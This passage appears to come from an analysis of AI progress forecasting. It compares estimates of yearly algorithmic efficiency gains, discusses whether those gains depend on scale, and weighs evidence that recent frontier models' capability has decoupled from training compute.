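*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year by subtracting growth in compute from growth in capability. The paper relies on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and its figure for how much compute helps comes from only two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

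| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone*, most capable models | about 6 (1 to 50) |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, models with the best methods | about 9 (3 to 40) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | about 3.5 |
| Epoch AI's input for the run-length limit | 3 (2 to 6) |

All of these treat efficiency gains as the same at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the paper suggests the gain could be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing LSTMs, an older design for processing text, with transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training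 data.

If gains depend on scale in this way, growth in compute caused part of the progress that the other studies credit to better methods. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress, and forecasts that assume its rate stays constant would be too optimistic.

### Does compute still track capability?

GPT-5 made the link between compute and capability look weaker. It scored 2.65 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, although it probably used less training compute. It also beat Grok 4, which scored 2.51. If GPT-5 used 5×10^25 FLOP, Grok 4 used about ten times as much and, with equally good methods, should have scored about 0.39 higher than GPT-5.

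GPT-5 was not the only example. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The compute used in the largest runs had grown fivefold a year over the same period, but models such as Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly outperform the best smaller ones. The largest runs may therefore be the wrong ones for forecasters to follow.

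*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that frontier capability began improving faster in spring 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. In tests on artificial data, the method reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time when there was none, so this is weak evidence by itself. But Epoch AI's capability index shows a similar change. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The compute data show no sign that the growth rate of training compute doubled at the same time.

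Epoch AI considers the weaker link temporary, because the compute used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total training compute once it makes up a large share of it. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on more reinforcement learning continuing to improve models at that scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that shortages of good training data and practice environments could prevent a return to the old trend.

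GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Outsiders lack compute estimates for these models, so they can't tell whether the scores came from larger training runs or better methods.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by extending the capability trend directly. *A Rosetta Stone* does this and projects a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, which it converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95 percent interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The projection needs no compute estimates, but it doesn't account for a slowdown in compute growth.
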